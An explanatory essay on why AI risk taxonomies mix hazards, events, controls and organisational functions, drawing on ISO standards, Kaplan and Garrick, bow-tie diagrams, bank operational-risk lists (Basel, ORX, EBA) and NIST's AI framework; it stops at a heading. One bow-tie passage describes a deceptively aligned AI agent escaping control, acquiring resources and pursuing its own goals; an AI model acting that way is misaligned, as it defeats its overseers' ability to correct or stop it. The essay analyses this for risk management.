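# Why AI risk taxonomies mix hazards, controls and organisational functions

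## What can appear in a list of AI risks

An AI risk taxonomy classifies the ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems can lead to harm. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend such taxonomies partly because they help people notice risks they would otherwise miss, and partly because they give managers and researchers a shared picture of what could go wrong. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point to a growing number of taxonomies, some about AI in general and others about a single area such as chatbots, mental health or deepfakes.

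Much of the vocabulary of AI risk comes from older fields, chiefly safety engineering and company management, and writers on AI have borrowed it loosely. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) observes that AI papers often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although each has its own meaning in its original field. Many lists of AI risks are similarly loose. Some entries name a source of harm, some name the harm, and others name a precaution or the people in charge of precautions. A list that puts these at the same level is a mixed list.

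### Six entries, sorted

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and someone at the bank writes down the risks:

- biased training data
- discriminatory decisions
- adversarial attack
- red-teaming
- inadequate monitoring
- risk committee

Training data are the past examples the system learned from. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system go wrong, and red-teaming is having friendly testers attempt the same thing first. Only some of the six entries could go wrong in the sense that a loan could, although all of them relate to risk and a colleague would probably accept the list. Three questions are enough to distinguish most of them.

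| Entry | Can it happen at a particular time? | Can the bank carry it out to change the risk? | Does it already name a loss? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | No, it is a standing condition | No | No | Risk source |
| Discriminatory decisions | Yes | No | Yes, people lose a fair chance of a loan | Consequence |
| Adversarial attack | Yes | No, an outsider does it | No, the attack may fail | Event |
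| Red-teaming | Yes | Yes | No | Control |
| Inadequate monitoring | No | No, though the bank can carry out monitoring | No | Missing control |
| Risk committee | No, only its meetings do | No, it gets other people to act | No | Organisational function |

A couple of these entries were hard to classify. An attacker also "carries out" an attack, so the middle question needs its clause about changing the risk. A decision made at a specific time is strictly an event, and the lost loan is its consequence, but the entry goes under consequences because the word "discriminatory" already implies that someone ended up worse off.

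### Where the definitions come from

Most of the official terms come from three documents. ISO 31073 is the risk vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces it unchanged. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), contains guidelines for organisations of any type and has nearly the same definitions. ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which ISO published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is for people who write product safety standards.

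ISO 31073 defines a risk source as any element that can give rise to risk, alone or together with others. It defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", which does not clearly separate the two. Ziosi and colleagues define a hazard more narrowly, as a property, condition or state that can cause harm if something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. They reserve "risk source" for things that are not harmful in themselves, including poor data quality and unclear authority to decide. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) instead treats biased training data as a "hazardous condition". The disagreement is small, and "risk source" is a safe label for biased data on either view.

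An event is an occurrence or a change in circumstances. A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects somebody's objectives, for better or worse. Harm is narrower. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Taken literally, this definition excludes an applicant whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan, because the applicant has not been injured. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a blog post by Leone de Castris from the Alan Turing Institute, also counts interference with a person's fundamental rights as harm. A list of AI risks needs a wider definition like this, one that also includes damage to society, or it would leave out most of what people worry about in lending, hiring and policing.

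A control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. Under ISO 31000, a policy, a device or an ordinary working practice can be a control, even if it does not have the effect people assumed it would.

ISO has no separate entry for an organisational function, meaning a standing responsibility such as risk oversight, internal audit or compliance. But ISO 31000 does make top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing it, and the bank's risk committee would be one of those bodies. The line between functions and controls is not sharp. ISO/IEC Guide 51 includes "supervision" and "organization of work" among its measures for reducing risk, so one could argue that a committee is a control too. A workable test is whether an item acts on a particular risk. A red-teaming exercise acts on the loan system, whereas the committee is responsible for every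 system the bank runs and changes the risk from any one of them only through what it gets other people to do.

Risk drivers and system properties also appear often in AI lists. ISO 31073 defines a risk driver as a factor with a major influence on risk, which could cover almost anything. The term is more useful for a background condition that makes many different risks more likely or weakens many controls at once. Commercial competition is the usual example, and Koessler and Schuett mention rivalry that leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. System properties are qualities that people want an AI system to have, such as transparency or robustness. The nearest official term is "vulnerability", which describes the absence of such qualities and is defined as an intrinsic property that leaves something susceptible to a risk source.

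These kinds overlap because, according to ISO's notes, an event can itself be a risk source. If a thief copies the bank's model, the theft is an event, but it is also the source of a fraud if the thief then uses the copy to work out which false applications will get through. Koessler and Schuett accept this overlap and generally use "risks" for both ultimate risks and their sources, because they think it often makes sense to assess a source as an intermediate risk. That seems fine for an analyst following one chain of causes. But the kind of an entry in a list depends partly on its place in a chain, so anyone sorting the list has to decide which chain it is about.

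### Two official meanings of "risk", and an older one

The word "risk" has two official meanings. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be positive or negative and the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Leone de Castris calls these the organisational approach and the product-safety approach.

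The organisational and safety senses of risk can give quite different answers. Suppose the bank's system turns down sound applicants from one district, the bank gains slightly from this, and nobody ever finds out. Unless fairness is among the bank's objectives, there is little organisational risk to report, but in the safety sense harm is almost certain. Leone de Castris describes a similar case, in which a technically sound and profitable system causes addiction in some of its users.

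The safety meaning of risk seems to fit better for AI that could do damage far outside the company that built it. Touzet and colleagues choose it for that reason, and add that many experts dislike ISO's inclusion of "upside" risk. Ziosi and colleagues combine the two approaches, taking the sequence of risk management steps from ISO 31000 and giving priority to Guide 51 for the content. The organisational wording may still change, since ISO was reviewing a committee draft of a third edition of ISO 31000 in early 2026.

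A definition from 1981 is more helpful than either for taking a list apart. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events fills one row of a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole table:

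R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a table of scenarios, with the probability and consequences of each. A hazard is the same table without the probability column. The paper objects to the popular formula "probability times consequence" because it can make a rare disaster equal to a frequent nuisance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million and a certain loss of $1,000 have the same product, but no sensible person would prepare for them in the same way. The paper also offers a looser definition, in which risk is hazard divided by safeguards. For example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner.

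In the bank's list, "adversarial attack" is the start of a scenario and "discriminatory decisions" is a consequence. "Red-teaming" fits none of the three columns because it is a safeguard. It counts as one even before anyone repairs the faults it finds, because Kaplan and Garrick include simple awareness among the safeguards. A driver who knows about a hole around the corner, for example, is in less danger from it than one who does not.

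### "Bias" and "adversarial attack"

Some terms are hard to classify because people use them for several kinds of thing. "Bias" is probably the hardest. At the bank, it could mean that the training records contain very few loans to people from one district, that the model scores those people lower than others with the same finances, or that they get fewer loans than they should. Any of these can occur without the others. Engineers can sometimes correct for unbalanced records during training, and a model that scores people fairly can still lead to unfair lending if branch staff override it only for some customers. The bank could address the first problem by collecting better records, the second by retraining the model, and the third by reopening refused cases.

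A list entry that reads only "bias" could refer to a hazard, an accident or a risk. Published examples put bias at different points in the chain from hazard to harm. In an example about public services, Touzet and colleagues treat biased training data as the hazardous condition and discriminatory allocation of resources as the accident. Khlaaf starts a step later, taking as the hazard a language model whose output encodes bias in ways that harm or benefit some groups disproportionately. The risk is a separate judgement about that hazard, with a severity of "critical" and a likelihood of "occasional" (between one in a thousand and one in ten). Khlaaf's description of the hazard already includes some of the harm, which shows how hard the stages are to separate, even for an author who is trying to.

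"Adversarial attack" can refer to an event, a vulnerability or a test. A security team that logs an adversarial attack on 4 May has recorded an event. An engineer who says the model is open to adversarial attack is describing a vulnerability, which existed before the attack and will remain until someone removes it. Researchers who run adversarial attacks on a model before release are testing it. Koessler and Schuett note that AI companies use "red teaming" for both tests of their security by people who think like attackers and attempts to draw harmful output from their own systems. Touzet and colleagues place red-teaming among the barriers that prevent an accident. The same typed input may therefore be an event or part of a control, depending on who sends it and why.

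Rewording an entry helps. A taxonomy of AI system failures that Koessler and Schuett reproduce lists "failure under adversarial attacks", which at least makes clear that the entry is about the system's response. It also lists "missing safety features", but that wording raises a different problem.

### "Lack of X"

Adding "lack of", "inadequate" or "poor" to the name of any control, function or desirable property produces something that sounds like a risk, such as lack of red-teaming, inadequate monitoring, poor transparency or lack of a risk committee. A list of risks can therefore grow as long as a list of precautions without adding any information about what might go wrong.

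Leone de Castris offers a tentative table mapping risk sources to hazards, intended to help organisations that are adopting AI spot the more common risks. The table lists lack of explainability, lack of fairness and lack of transparency as risk sources. It lists "lack of accountability" and "lack of full control over the model" as hazards, in the same column as information leaks and inaccurate outputs. The table works well as a reminder for managers, but it is harder to use as a map of causes because the hazards column mixes events, such as an information leak, with ongoing conditions, such as a lack of accountability for that leak.

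Such entries are defensible. Under ISO 31073, an event can be something expected that does not happen. If the bank's monthly check of refusals was due on 1 June and nobody ran it, the missed check is an event with a date. ISO's "risk source" is also broad enough to include an absence. But "inadequate monitoring" does not answer Kaplan and Garrick's first question, which is what can happen. With inadequate monitoring, the bank could overlook an attack, fail to see that the economy had changed and the old loan records were no longer a good guide, or leave complaints from one district unread for a year. These are different scenarios, each with its own likelihood and loss.

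The organisational meaning of risk complicates matters further, because the same failing can be both a consequence and a source of risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the objectives in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI inside organisations, include transparency and accountability. If a company adopts transparency as an objective and falls short of it, the shortfall is a consequence under ISO's definition. A safety engineer at the same company would also be correct to call the lack of transparency a source of risk, and would want to know what it might lead to.

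### The bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram gives each kind of entry its own place. An event sits in the middle, with its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Lines run from the causes to the event and from the event to the consequences, forming the shape of a bow tie. Controls sit on these lines. Those on the left make the event less likely, and those on the right limit the damage if it happens.

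In a diagram of a kitchen fire, the event in the middle is a pan of oil catching fire. The causes on the left are a cook who wanders off and a thermostat that sticks, and the consequences on the right are burns, smoke damage and the loss of the house. A kitchen timer and an automatic cut-out are controls on the left-hand lines, and a smoke alarm and a fire blanket are controls on the right-hand lines. A flat battery in the smoke alarm is a gap on one of the right-hand lines where a control should be, not a cause of the fire or a form of damage. The family's arrangement for one of them to test the alarm every month is a function, which keeps several controls in working order but is not on the diagram. Lack of sleep throughout the household is a driver, because it makes people more likely to forget the pan, the timer and the battery.

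All of the bank's six entries except the risk committee have a place on the diagram. Suppose the event is that the system starts to refuse sound applicants from one district. Biased training data is on the left, as a cause. For this event, the adversarial attack is also a cause, because somebody might corrupt the records on purpose. Red-teaming is a control on the lines between those causes and the event. Discriminatory decisions, in the sense of people going without loans they should have had, are on the right, as a consequence. Inadequate monitoring is a weak control between the event and that consequence, because good monitoring would have caught the pattern within a week or two.

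Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram for a much larger event, in which people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. One cause they list is deceptive alignment, where a system appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The preventive barriers include red-teaming and limits on computing power. The right side of the diagram shows the consequences, in which the agent acquires resources and pursues its own goals. The barriers on that side include an internationally coordinated shutdown and an incident response plan.

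The bow-tie diagram is built around one event, so the position of each item depends on which event the analyst picks. If the attack is in the middle, for example, the refusals move to the right. A driver such as competition affects so many lines at once that it has no natural place in the diagram. Still, the bow-tie makes it hard to mistake a precaution for a loss, and banks use much the same separation when they keep distinct lists of causes, events and impacts.

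### What makes a list a taxonomy

Classification has a few old rules. Each level should use a single principle of division, the categories should not overlap, and together they should cover the subject. Koessler and Schuett give the last two as what the makers of risk taxonomies typically intend. (They also distinguish typologies, which rest on concepts, from taxonomies, which rest on data, but say that in practice people often call both "taxonomies".)

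Following the rule about a single principle is the most effective way to satisfy the other two. A bookshop with shelves for "French", "history" and "large" could put a large French history on any of the three. The bank's list has the same defect. A single run of unfair refusals could go under biased training data, discriminatory decisions and inadequate monitoring, and anyone adding up the entries would count it three times. Kaplan and Garrick guard against this double counting by requiring, in a footnote, that categories of scenario be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears in more than one.

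A taxonomy can use several principles of classification if it keeps them separate. Koessler and Schuett describe a typology in which researchers at Google DeepMind classify AI accidents by two principles. The first is the technical source of the problem, which can be a badly specified goal that the system exploits, a wrong goal that it learns, or both. The second is the path to catastrophe, which involves either a system that seeks power or several systems interacting. Crossing the two principles gives six combinations, two of which were empty. Finding these is useful because an empty combination is either impossible or overlooked, and a list that mixes principles would not show it.

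Full coverage is the hardest rule to meet. Koessler and Schuett doubt that a risk taxonomy can often be complete in practice, and advise companies to keep at least two that complement each other. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with this by adding a category called "other" for every scenario nobody had thought of. They wanted analysts to assign this category a probability too, and to justify it with evidence. Analysts always have some evidence, because they know that nothing in the category has happened yet. Any scenario that had happened would be listed separately.

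Many useful lists do not try to follow these rules. A catalogue aims to be complete and easy to search, so an entry can appear under two headings without harm, as in the index of a book. Koessler and Schuett point out that OpenAI explicitly said the list of risks it published with its GPT-4 model was not a taxonomy. A risk register is a company's working record of the risks it has identified. Ziosi and colleagues want it to include the scope and assumptions behind the search, the methods, and a history of changes. Registers also commonly give each risk an owner, which ISO 31073 defines as the person or body with the accountability and authority to manage it. "Inadequate monitoring" can be a sensible entry in a register, where a named person must fix it by a set date. In a catalogue, it is at worst a duplicate. It breaks the rules only in a taxonomy, and only if the entries around it are losses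 and attacks.

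## How banks separated causes, events and impacts

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's risks through a shared set of categories, owners and reports. In a bank, much of it concerns money that the bank lends or invests, such as loans that borrowers fail to repay. Operational risk concerns the running of the bank itself, and includes mistyped payments, fraud, power cuts and discrimination claims. It is the part of ERM closest to AI risk, because both combine human error, faulty software, deliberate attacks and harm to customers. Banks and their regulators have been trying to fit operational risks into a single list for more than twenty years.

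The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, defined operational risk by its causes: people, processes, systems and external events. But in practice, banks record losses by event. Cech points out in *Causal Taxonomy* that causes received much less attention than events as the discipline developed. One likely reason is that an event such as a duplicate payment has a date and an amount, while its cause can be a matter of opinion. The clerk may have been tired or badly trained, or the software may have had no check for duplicates. Accountants have to book the loss before anyone determines the cause.

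### Seven types of event

ORX, an association of financial firms that studies operational risk, says in *Developing an industry risk taxonomy* that the committee designed its list mainly with financial losses and capital in mind. Capital is the money a bank holds to absorb losses. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) reproduces the list, which has seven top-level types, sub-categories below them and examples at the third level.

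Suppose criminals steal a password from a company that maintains a bank's loan system. They use it to log in and copy the records of 40,000 applicants. The bank takes the system offline for two days, compensates the applicants and pays a fine. Parts of this incident fit four of the seven types.

| Basel event type | What it covers | Part of the incident that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Fraud, theft or deliberate rule-breaking that involves an insider | None, unless an employee helped |
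| External fraud | Fraud or theft by outsiders, including hacking | The theft of the records |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law, injury claims, discrimination | None |
| Clients, products and business practices | Negligent or unintentional failures towards clients, and flawed products | The breach of the applicants' privacy |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism | None |
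| Business disruption and system failures | Failures of hardware, software, telecommunications or utilities | The two days offline |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed transactions, data-entry errors, problems with suppliers | The supplier's failure to protect its password |

If the incident costs €5 million in total, a bank that regards it as a theft will record the full amount under external fraud. Another bank might regard it as a failure to protect clients and record the loss under the category "clients, products and business practices". Both choices are reasonable. But a regulator who wanted to know how much hacking had cost banks that year could not get the answer from either category's total, because hacking losses would be split between the two and external fraud also includes forgery and robbery.

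The examples at the third level are somewhat mixed. Most are events, such as forgery or a missed deadline, but some are missing controls ("legal documents missing") or arrangements that are not failures ("outsourcing"). This probably caused few problems while banks used the list only to sort losses. Banks record a missing document as a loss only after it has cost them money, so there is always a real event behind the entry. When people use the same kind of list to think about what might go wrong next year, there may be no event behind an entry.

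### Why banks went beyond the Basel types

In a 2018 survey of 44 of the world's largest financial firms, ORX found that 90% were using more than the Basel types. It analysed more than 4,000 lines of data to find what the firms' own lists had in common. Many firms had kept the seven Basel types and added a more detailed level underneath. The firms that had moved furthest from the Basel types typically had about twice as many top-level categories, including the risks that worried them most at the time. *An emergent taxonomy for operational risk*, by Carrivick, Bishop and colleagues, still describes the Basel types as universally adopted and as a basis for sharing data between institutions.

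Carrivick and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Over about fifteen years, cyber risk, third-party risk (from suppliers and other outside firms) and conduct risk (from how a firm and its staff treat customers and markets) came to dominate boardroom agendas. More recently, firms shifted their focus from measuring capital to managing risk.

The second reason matters because managers want more from a list of risks than statisticians do. Boultwood and Switzer (2025), in *ERM*, recommend describing the categories in company policy so that the owner of each risk is accountable for dealing with it. If everyone also uses the same scales for probability and impact, managers can add risks up, track trends and set priorities. The categories also allow for local vocabulary. In their example, American staff write "Competitive Compression of Trust Fees" and British staff write "Trust Cost Competition",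 but head office receives both as "budget adequacy and pressures". The Open Risk Manual's *Risk Taxonomy* adds that a taxonomy helps managers identify risks and supports internal controls. Boards also commonly set a risk appetite, the amount of risk they are willing to accept, for each main category.

ORX lists other uses for a taxonomy, such as risk and control self-assessments, scenario analysis and early-warning indicators. It also says that firms often build their committees, and sometimes their organisational structure, around the same categories, which makes a taxonomy hard to change.

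These purposes conflict. Losses can be added up properly only if each belongs to one category, whereas accountability works best if each category matches somebody's job. If a bank has a head of information security and a separate team that manages suppliers, both need to know about the stolen password, and both could reasonably want the €5 million in their own figures. A list for managers can also mix impacts with other kinds of category. The top level that Boultwood and Switzer propose has six categories: operational, business, strategic, reputational, financial, and ESG (environmental, social and governance). A damaged reputation usually follows from some other failure, so "reputational" is arguably an impact, and the same failure could also appear under "operational".

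### Whether cyber and third party are risks, causes or impacts

ORX reported an ongoing debate over whether certain themes should be risk categories or be treated as causes or impacts. Some firms avoided the choice by using flags, which are labels staff attach to a loss in addition to its category. A bank could record the stolen password once, as external fraud, and flag it as both "cyber" and "third party".

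The main argument for giving cyber its own category is that a board should be able to see a major risk without searching for it. The main objection is that the term "cyber attack" describes how something happened. An attack can lead to a theft, an outage or a privacy claim, so a bank that already has categories for those would have two places to record each such loss. Third-party risk is similar, because a supplier's failure is a cause from the point of view of the bank whose payments stop. Conduct is probably the hardest of the three to classify. Mis-selling a pension is an event, a bonus scheme that rewards mis-selling is a cause, and customers losing their savings is an impact. All of them could be called conduct risk, and ORX found that firms still differed significantly in how they treated it.

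The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, faced these questions when it wrote a new taxonomy of operational losses. The EBA's *Final Report on the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025) describes its consultation with banks on a draft that put cyber attacks under external fraud and other cybersecurity losses under system failures. Some respondents said the two could be difficult to tell apart, and suggested a flag. The EBA agreed and removed the category because cyber losses could fall under several event types. Some respondents also wanted more categories for system failures, including one for disruption to suppliers and their suppliers, because banks increasingly rely on cloud computing. The EBA instead merged the draft's categories for network, software and hardware failures into one, and used a flag for third parties.

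The same argument arose over greenwashing, where a firm exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Most respondents regarded it as a factor that affects existing risks, such as conduct or litigation, and some said it was not a risk in itself. The EBA made greenwashing a flag and let banks choose the event type.

Flags seem to be the better solution if the aim is to measure a theme. They give a total for cyber losses while leaving each loss in its existing category. However, staff have to apply them consistently, and a flag doesn't automatically have an owner as a category does. Early evidence from ORX's members still supports using them. ORX's *The power of a common language*, which covers the first round of loss data that banks and insurers submitted under the ORX categories, gives third-party risk as an example of a risk that becomes visible only through second-level categories and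 flags. The data were still partial, but "third party" was already a first-level category in that taxonomy, so giving a theme its own category evidently does not gather all of its losses in one place.

### The ORX lists of events, causes and impacts

ORX published its own list of event types in 2019. Carrivick and colleagues describe how they built it from the taxonomies that fifty-eight large financial institutions were using, and kept two more institutions' taxonomies for validation. The list has 16 risks at the first level and 61 at the second.

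Banks are likely to recognise the categories this method produces, but a list built from other lists can inherit their faults. If most of the fifty-eight institutions treat third party as a risk, the combined list will probably include it, whether or not it belongs there. Checking the combined list against two more institutions can show whether their risks fit somewhere in it, but two is a small number, and their lists may well have the same faults.

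In November 2020, ORX added separate lists of causes and impacts, which it had developed with the consultancy Oliver Wyman from data on 50 firms. According to its *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020), ORX wanted to cover the whole chain from cause to event to impact, as in a bow-tie diagram. Most firms still listed Basel's four causes (people, process, systems and external), and some had added others. Firms' lists of financial impacts were also fairly uniform, because accounting standards and regulations determine most of these impacts.

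Other impacts varied much more. Some firms classified them by how the organisation suffers, such as through a worse reputation, and others by who suffers, such as customers. An outline that ORX published in 2018 combined both approaches in one list: financial, regulatory, client and customer, reputational, and internal operational and employee. A bank that loses customers' trust could therefore classify the impact as either "client and customer" or "reputational". This overlap matters less than one between event types, because one event can have many impacts and nobody expects to choose only one.

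With the categories from that outline, the stolen password might look like this:

| List | Entries for the incident |
|---|---|
| Causes | External events (criminals stole the password); process (the bank allowed suppliers to log in with a password alone) |
| Event | Information security, including cyber |
| Impacts | Financial (compensation and the fine); regulatory (an investigation); client and customer (40,000 people lose their privacy); reputational (some applicants go elsewhere); internal operational and employee (staff process loans by hand for two days) |
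| Flags | Cyber; third party |

The €5 million now counts once, under information security, and the record still includes the supplier's role and the harm to the applicants. It also lists the bank's failure to require a second login check under "process", as a cause of this particular theft. This is more informative than an entry such as "inadequate access control" in a general list of risks. However, there is no separate list of controls, so whoever fills in the record has to remember to look for the ones that failed. In 2023, ORX published additional guidance on control failures, among other subjects, which suggests that users had found them difficult to place.

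### Testing the ORX categories

ORX's event list should contain only events, but many of its headings do not name events. The 2018 version had 15 first-level headings, and the final 2019 list had 16. Read literally, the 2018 headings fall into roughly four groups.

| What the words name | First-level headings in the 2018 version |
|---|---|
| Something that happens | Fraud; financial crime |
| Work that a department does | Legal; regulatory compliance; financial reporting and tax; data management; transaction processing |
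| A safeguard, or the condition it protects | Business continuity; information security, including cyber; physical security and safety |
| A theme or a possible cause | Conduct; third party; technology; people; model |

Some of these could be classified differently. Transaction processing, for example, is an activity as much as a department's responsibility. But only two of the 15 headings clearly name something that can happen at a particular time. The same outline also lists "people" and "technology" as causes, so a loss due to an untrained employee could have "people" as both its cause and its event. The final list still has conduct, third party and information security at the first level. ORX's *Operational risk reference taxonomy guidance* describes all three as commonly debated and includes advice on overlaps between event types.

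The list's short headings are still usable, because the guidance gives specific examples of events for every first-level risk. "Third party" is short for events in which a third party fails, and a risk manager who has read the guidance will not record the existence of a supplier as a loss. The headings also correspond to the people who will have to act, which is one of the main purposes of an ERM taxonomy. Even the Basel types do this to some extent, since the textbook *Operational Risk Management* notes that they can be related to departments.

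The EBA used the same reasoning when respondents complained that its two model categories did not match how banks manage models. (A model here is any calculation method that a bank relies on, with or without AI.) One category covers errors in a model's design, and the other covers mistakes in implementing or using it. The EBA kept the categories separate because different parts of a bank generally handle them. So the way a bank divides its work can determine the categories of a list that is officially about events.

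Carrivick and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty making the categories both exclusive and complete. The data alone did not produce exclusive categories, so they sometimes needed industry experts to help narrow the scope of a risk or separate it from neighbouring risks. ORX presents its cause and impact lists as a reference for firms to compare themselves with, not as a standard to adopt in full.

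### The European rules of 2026

The EU now requires banks above a certain size to use a similar combination of exclusive categories and flags. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) adopts the EBA's taxonomy with small changes. It came into force on 23 September 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). Banks must put each loss under one of the seven Basel types and one of 26 second-level categories, with no category for "other", and then add every flag that applies. Eleven of the flags are for themes such as cyber, third party and business continuity, and four are for lines of business.

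Under these rules the stolen password is external fraud, in the second-level category "data theft and manipulation", with flags for cyber, third party and retail banking. Its €5 million loss counts once in the bank's total, but in full in both the cyber and third-party figures, so adding those two figures together would count it twice.

The EBA designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, but the regulation requires a bank to choose the "most relevant" category when a loss fits more than one. This rule is sensible, but it makes exclusivity depend partly on the judgement of whoever records the loss, so two banks could record the same theft differently.

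During the consultation, one respondent complained that the draft mixed risk types, causes and control failures. The EBA acknowledged the problem and rearranged the second-level categories. It also dropped a distinction between intentional and accidental money laundering, after respondents said risk managers would often not know anyone's intentions. Some respondents noticed that the category for mistreating clients left out discrimination against people who were only applying to open an account. The EBA widened it to include potential customers, so losses from unfair loan refusals now clearly belong there.

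Some control failures remain. The category "financial crime" includes failures in "know your customer" checks, which banks carry out to find out who their customers are and whether their money is legitimate. It is reasonable to record these failures alongside crimes because they can lead directly to a loss. Respondents had pointed out that a regulator can fine a bank for deficient checks even if no criminal has used it to launder money. The case for listing these failures would be much weaker if nobody enforced the checks, because the loss would then depend on a criminal taking advantage of the gap.

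The EBA considered adding causes to the taxonomy but decided against it, arguing that the categories and flags were already detailed enough for banks and regulators to identify the main causes. This seems doubtful for the stolen password. The record would show that outsiders had stolen data in a cyber attack involving a supplier. It would not show whether the supplier's employee had fallen for a fake email or reused an old password, or that the bank had never asked suppliers for a second login check. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

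## NIST: risks, desirable properties and management functions

Banks built their lists of risks from recorded losses and from each other's categories. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, started its work on AI risk from the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and a US executive order on AI in federal agencies. All three mostly describe what good AI is like, so a list of risks based on them is likely to include desirable properties.

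### The draft taxonomy of 2021

NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a short discussion paper meant to encourage agreement on terms, proposes three "broad categories of risk sources".

| Category | What belongs in it | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Technical design attributes | Qualities that designers control and can measure automatically | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience or security |
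| How people perceive AI systems | Anything that needs human judgement | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias |
| Guiding policies and principles | The values of a society | Fairness, accountability, transparency |

The categories differ in who or what can assess their entries. A computer can measure accuracy, a person has to judge whether an explanation makes sense, and a society decides what counts as fair. This is a sensible principle for an agency that specialises in measurement, because it shows which qualities an engineer could specify numerically. But the entries are all worded as desirable properties rather than sources of harm.

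The technical attributes are easy to reword as risk sources. Inaccuracy is one, since a loan model that underestimates applicants will refuse people who would have repaid. The guiding principles are harder to reword because they are norms, or "broader societal determinations of value" in NIST's words. A norm is a standard for judging what happens, so it cannot itself happen or cause a loss. If a bank refuses applicants unfairly, the refusals cause the loss, and fairness is the reason for calling them wrong. Accountability applies even later, because NIST ties it to who is responsible once something has gone wrong. Transparency is the closest to a risk source, since users who know little about a model may make bad assumptions about it.

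According to NIST, principles enter risk management when experts translate them into technical requirements, which engineers later translate into measures. A bank might turn fairness into a requirement that equally creditworthy applicants from two districts have similar approval rates, and then measure the gap every month. The principle helps the bank decide which outcomes to count as harm, so it belongs with the criteria for assessing risks.

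The categories also overlap. Privacy is one of NIST's examples of a guiding principle, but the detailed list puts it under perception. A table comparing the taxonomy with the three policy documents lists "regularly monitored", a control, among the guiding principles.

The law firm Burges Salmon wrote that the draft identified "three main categories of risk", which is a fair reading of NIST's wording. NIST soon changed it, and Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022) describes the next version, in which the same three groups defined the characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. According to *NIST Will Cultivate Trust in AI by Developing a Framework* (2022), one commenter argued that guiding principles should be a foundation for the other attributes, not a parallel class. Another pointed out that security, which NIST had classed as technical,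 also depends on how people deploy and use a system. NIST dropped the three groups in its second draft, and researchers at UC Berkeley commended it for removing a "confusing split".

### Functions and characteristics in the 2023 framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations of any size in any sector. It has one list of the properties AI systems should have and another of what organisations should do.

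The first list contains seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity (with reliability), safety, security (with resilience), accountability (with transparency), explainability (with interpretability), privacy, and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control. The other list has four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, roles, training and the organisation's attitude to risk.
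- **Map** covers the purpose and setting of a particular system, and the effects it might have.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking.
- **Manage** covers deciding which risks to treat first, treating them, and responding to incidents.

NIST uses "function" to mean a group of activities, which is broader than a standing responsibility such as internal audit. Govern includes several such responsibilities, such as executive leadership's responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The other three functions contain many controls, such as regular safety tests and ways to switch a system off. The four functions have 72 subcategories.

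Separating the lists makes it clear how each relates to risk. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and warns that neglecting the characteristics can increase both. So a lack of robustness affects many risks but need not be a risk itself. The lists are linked under Measure, where seven consecutive subcategories each cover the evaluation of one characteristic. A bank with no risk committee would find this gap under Govern, as unfinished work, and would not need to list it as a risk alongside discriminatory decisions.

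However, the framework does not list the risks to manage. Under one subcategory, organisations are meant to measure the risks "enumerated during the MAP function", and under Map they are meant to estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they have identified. They have to supply the scenarios, categories and scales themselves. They also have to decide how much risk to accept, which NIST explicitly does not prescribe. NIST gives examples of harm to people, organisations and ecosystems, but only as prompts.

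This is reasonable for a guide that hospitals, banks and games companies must all be able to use. But two banks could follow it faithfully and produce risk registers with no headings in common, so nobody could add up their results. NIST originally intended to provide more, since the framework's stated aims include offering a taxonomy of AI risk.

NIST also mixes categories in an appendix, which lists 14 "AI-specific risks" that are new or greater compared with traditional software. Outdated training data is a source of risk, and the environmental effect of computing is a consequence. "Underdeveloped software testing standards" and the inability to detect side effects are missing controls, while scale and complexity are properties of the system. The appendix is meant to explain how AI differs from other software, and a mixed list works well enough for that. But an organisation looking for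 a starting list for the Map function would probably find this one and copy the missing controls into its register as risks.

### The twelve risks of the Generative AI Profile

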